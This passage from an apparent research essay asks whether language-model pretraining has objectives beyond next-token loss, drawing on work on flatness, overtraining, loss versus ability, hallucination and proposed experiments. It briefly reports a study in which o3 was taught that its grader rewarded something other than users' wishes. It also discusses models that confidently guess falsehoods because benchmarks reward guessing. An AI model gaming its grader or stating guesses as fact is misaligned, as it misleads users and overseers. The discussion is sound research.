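With $\alpha=0.1$ and $r=1$, the difference shrinks by 1% at each step. Because $y$ is unpredictable, the errors never stop, and the weights drift towards equality even though this doesn't lower the average loss. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for training on small random batches, assuming that the minima form a smooth surface. On a third task, the ordinary network had a sharpness of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the one with the harmful target.

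Models at the lowest loss would write the same text, but they differ in how well they support later learning. Flatness meets the definition of a higher-order objective, since training increases it although the loss doesn't include it. But the drift toward flatness comes from the ordinary update rule acting on one batch after another, not from a longer loop, so a defender of the narrow view only has to add that rule to the explanation. Nobody can yet repeat the test on web text, because no model comes near the lowest possible loss there.

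### When a lower loss gives a worse model

Later experiments on natural text found cases where the model with the lower loss did worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model improved on every test as pretraining continued. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2% to 3% worse on several tests than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

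To find out why, the researchers trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed its predictions. Past some point, this growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of more pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed step size had a similar effect. But the problem didn't appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights, at least with up to 3 trillion tokens of training.

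Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, kept the data and model size fixed and varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For an OLMo-2 model with a billion weights, the usual setting of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.609. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses, 2.621 and 2.706, but both models did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The best fine-tuned results came from 0.3, so a developer who chose the setting with the lowest loss would have missed them. In the largest model tested, with 4 billion weights, the setting with the lowest loss also gave the best results after fine-tuning. Lower loss tended to go with better fine-tuned results overall, and Han and colleagues warn that in very large models, low loss may matter more than adaptability.

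The size of the training steps can have a similar effect. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained without this reduction could do poorly after pretraining but best after fine-tuning. One possible reason is that small final steps leave the weights at a sharper minimum. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tested this by continuing to pretrain a model with 3 billion weights, with and without the reduction. Sharpness was similar in both runs, but according to the paper, 2,000 steps were probably too few to tell.

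These results show that a lower pretraining loss doesn't always produce a better finished model, but they don't show that pretraining has another objective. If pretraining had been selecting for adaptability, longer training shouldn't have made OLMo-1B harder to adapt. Adaptability becomes a goal through the developer's choice of criterion.

### How closely loss tracks ability

Across generations of models, loss has been a good guide to ability. Pachocki argues that developers should use it as a shared measure of progress, and published the losses of OpenAI's pretrained models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models, beginning with GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In *The Case Against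 a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that models have advanced in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as their loss has improved.

However, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) infers that most of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from post-training. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) makes the related point for Anthropic that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures from Kaplan's post, with ability measured on an index that Anthropic uses.

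| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Both views predict this pattern, because o1 and o3 went through much more reinforcement learning. The comparison would count against the narrow view of pretraining only if the models had also received the same post-training.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the contribution of pretraining loss from that of other improvements. For 19 open reasoning models, Ivanov predicted scores on a similar index from the pretrained model's loss and the finished model's release date. Together these explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the yearly rise among the best open models. The release date stands in for everything that improved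 apart from loss, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so we can't tell from this figure which of them mattered.

Measurement problems limit what anyone can conclude from OpenAI's numbers. The sample of code was small, and the models didn't all divide text into tokens the same way. Some critics also suspected that newer models did well because developers had trained them on more code. This is less of a worry because Ivanov's result was about the same whether the loss was measured on code, web text or other material. As an extreme example of loss not reflecting ability, Ivanov notes that a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

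The close relationship supports the view that better token prediction drives much of the improvement in pretrained models. It can't show that the loss is the only influence, because developers who choose better data or designs may both lower the loss and raise ability. The sudden acceleration might mean that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, the longest of the loops. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation, that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then applied two years of delayed research and unused computing power at once.

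### Why models state falsehoods confidently

Confident errors are a useful test case because both the token loss and a longer loop may contribute to them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors partly to pretraining and partly to benchmarks that reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining leads to errors on facts without a pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20% of such facts wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find new ones. When the model hasn't learned a date, it still writes one, because text about birthdays usually contains dates and rarely "I don't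 know". It may give each date a probability of only about 1 in 365, but the sentence sounds certain because people state birthdays that way.

Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to keep the ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns

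$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

on average, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only if the model is more than 75% sure.

If the pretraining part of the explanation is right, errors should be concentrated on rare facts, and repeating a fact in the training text should reduce errors about it, regardless of the benchmark. If the benchmark part is right, changing the scoring should make finished models guess less, even if they start from the same pretrained model and know no more facts.

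Some evidence supports the first part. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that post-training made the match worse. We would expect this if pretraining rewards accurate probabilities and something later doesn't, but it doesn't show that benchmarks were the cause. Kalai and colleagues proved their pretraining result mathematically and surveyed existing benchmarks, but didn't train models under competing scoring rules. Training models with those rules as rewards would test reinforcement learning. Testing the effect of benchmarks would require training every model the same way and changing only the rule for choosing among them.

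### Cutting a gradient path

One way to test whether training relies on later losses to shape earlier computations is to block that influence and change nothing else. Wu and colleagues did this, and the loss on web text rose only slightly. But their models were small, and nobody seems to have repeated the test at a larger scale. Their texts were also only 64 tokens long. In a text of 4,096 tokens, only about 3% of the pairs of an earlier computation and a later prediction are within 64 tokens of each other.

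A stronger test would use long texts and block credit only beyond a chosen distance, such as 64, 512 or 2,048 tokens. If pretraining is local in practice, changing this distance should have little effect on the loss. If pretraining builds long-range structure by rewarding early preparation, the loss on later tokens should rise as the distance shrinks, probably more in larger models.

A model with blocked credit may also learn more slowly or need different settings, so researchers would have to retune each version and train it until it stopped improving. Blocking credit would still leave the effects of circuit sharing.

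Even a large effect would be consistent with the narrow view of the loss, because the blocked terms are part of the loss's own gradient. It would be more surprising if an ability still appeared with all of those terms blocked. Implicit meta-learning came close to this when a model learned to rely more on definitions with one tag than on those with another.

### Changing only the selection among runs

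Researchers could isolate the effect of selection by training twenty models on the same text, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the texts. They would keep the models whose losses were nearly equal, then choose one at random, one by a programming test and one by readers' ratings. They would then train twenty new versions of each chosen model on the same further text and repeat the process.

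On the narrow view, selection can keep a lucky run, but there is no reason to expect its advantage to grow if later training is identical. On the strongest version of the longer-loop view, small advantages should accumulate over the rounds and extend to tasks the test didn't include. If selection produced long-run aims, the chosen models should also behave differently when those aims conflict with a good score.

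Luck would be the main confound. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of twenty models will on average score 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If half the variation in scores is chance, that lead should shrink to about 0.93 on a new test, even if selection worked as well as it could. Researchers would also need to match losses separately on code, essays and other kinds of text. Otherwise, the model that scores best on the programming test might simply be the one with the lowest loss on code.

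Krueger and colleagues showed that selection can favour behaviour that the gradient opposes, but only in very small learners. In language models, the closest comparison is the choice of weight decay, where the setting with the best loss differed from the one with the best final results. But those models had different losses, and the researchers selected only once. Nobody appears to have published an experiment with matched losses and repeated selection at scale, probably because it would require dozens of pretraining runs.

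### Making the two objectives conflict

The most direct test would train a model on a case where accurate next-token prediction and the suspected higher objective call for different predictions. Murphy and Megan suggest how to do this for a pretrained model. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text. In 9,999 cases it is followed by an ordinary sentence, and in the remaining case by a strange string of symbols and then a long run of the letter "a". A model that only matches the training text should give the strange string a probability of 1 in 10,000 after "this", while a model that steers towards predictable text should give it a higher probability, because the run of "a"s is easy to predict. If the loss on ordinary text is 3 nats per token, the total loss over 100 of these letters would be about 300 nats lower.

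Models often estimate rare events badly, so the test needs a second string that is just as rare but leads to random letters. If the model gave the first string a higher probability than the second, that would be evidence of steering. Murphy and Megan would be surprised to find steering in GPT-3, and someone who believes in longer loops needn't expect it after pretraining on fixed text either. People holding the two views would expect different results only if developers had also selected models by their loss on text those models wrote.

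An earlier experiment by Murphy and Megan shows how easily such a test can mislead. They asked models to choose at random between an answer labelled A and one labelled B, one toxic and the other harmless. Across 1,088 prompts, the original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference between the letters, while three of the four fine-tuned versions favoured the letter of the harmless answer. Because the letters themselves are neutral, this preference could reflect lookahead, but a model could also have learned to avoid any token that appears next to toxic text in the prompt, without considering what it would write next.

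One proposed experiment compares prompts that call for only the letter of the chosen answer with prompts that call for repeating the whole answer. A model that looks ahead should avoid the toxic option more strongly in the second case, because choosing it then means writing the toxic words.

Højmark and colleagues ran a conflict test on a large model, o3, by teaching it that its grader rewarded something different from what its users wanted. But their test concerned reward after reinforcement learning, and no comparable test of a large pretrained model seems to exist.

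### Disagreements about the word

Some of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the results of these experiments. Sutton requires a goal to involve changing the world, so no finding about pretraining on fixed text could show that pretraining has a goal. Similarly, whether flatness counts as an objective depends on whether the word covers any quantity that training reliably increases or only the written loss.

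The choice of data raises the same problem. Two people can agree on how a team's tests shape its training text and its next model, but still disagree about whether the team's criterion for choosing text is an objective of training or only of the team. No further training run could settle this, because they disagree about where training begins and ends.

A test like the maze with blue doors and red boxes can help determine whether a trained model has a learned goal. That question is separate from what to call the training objective.
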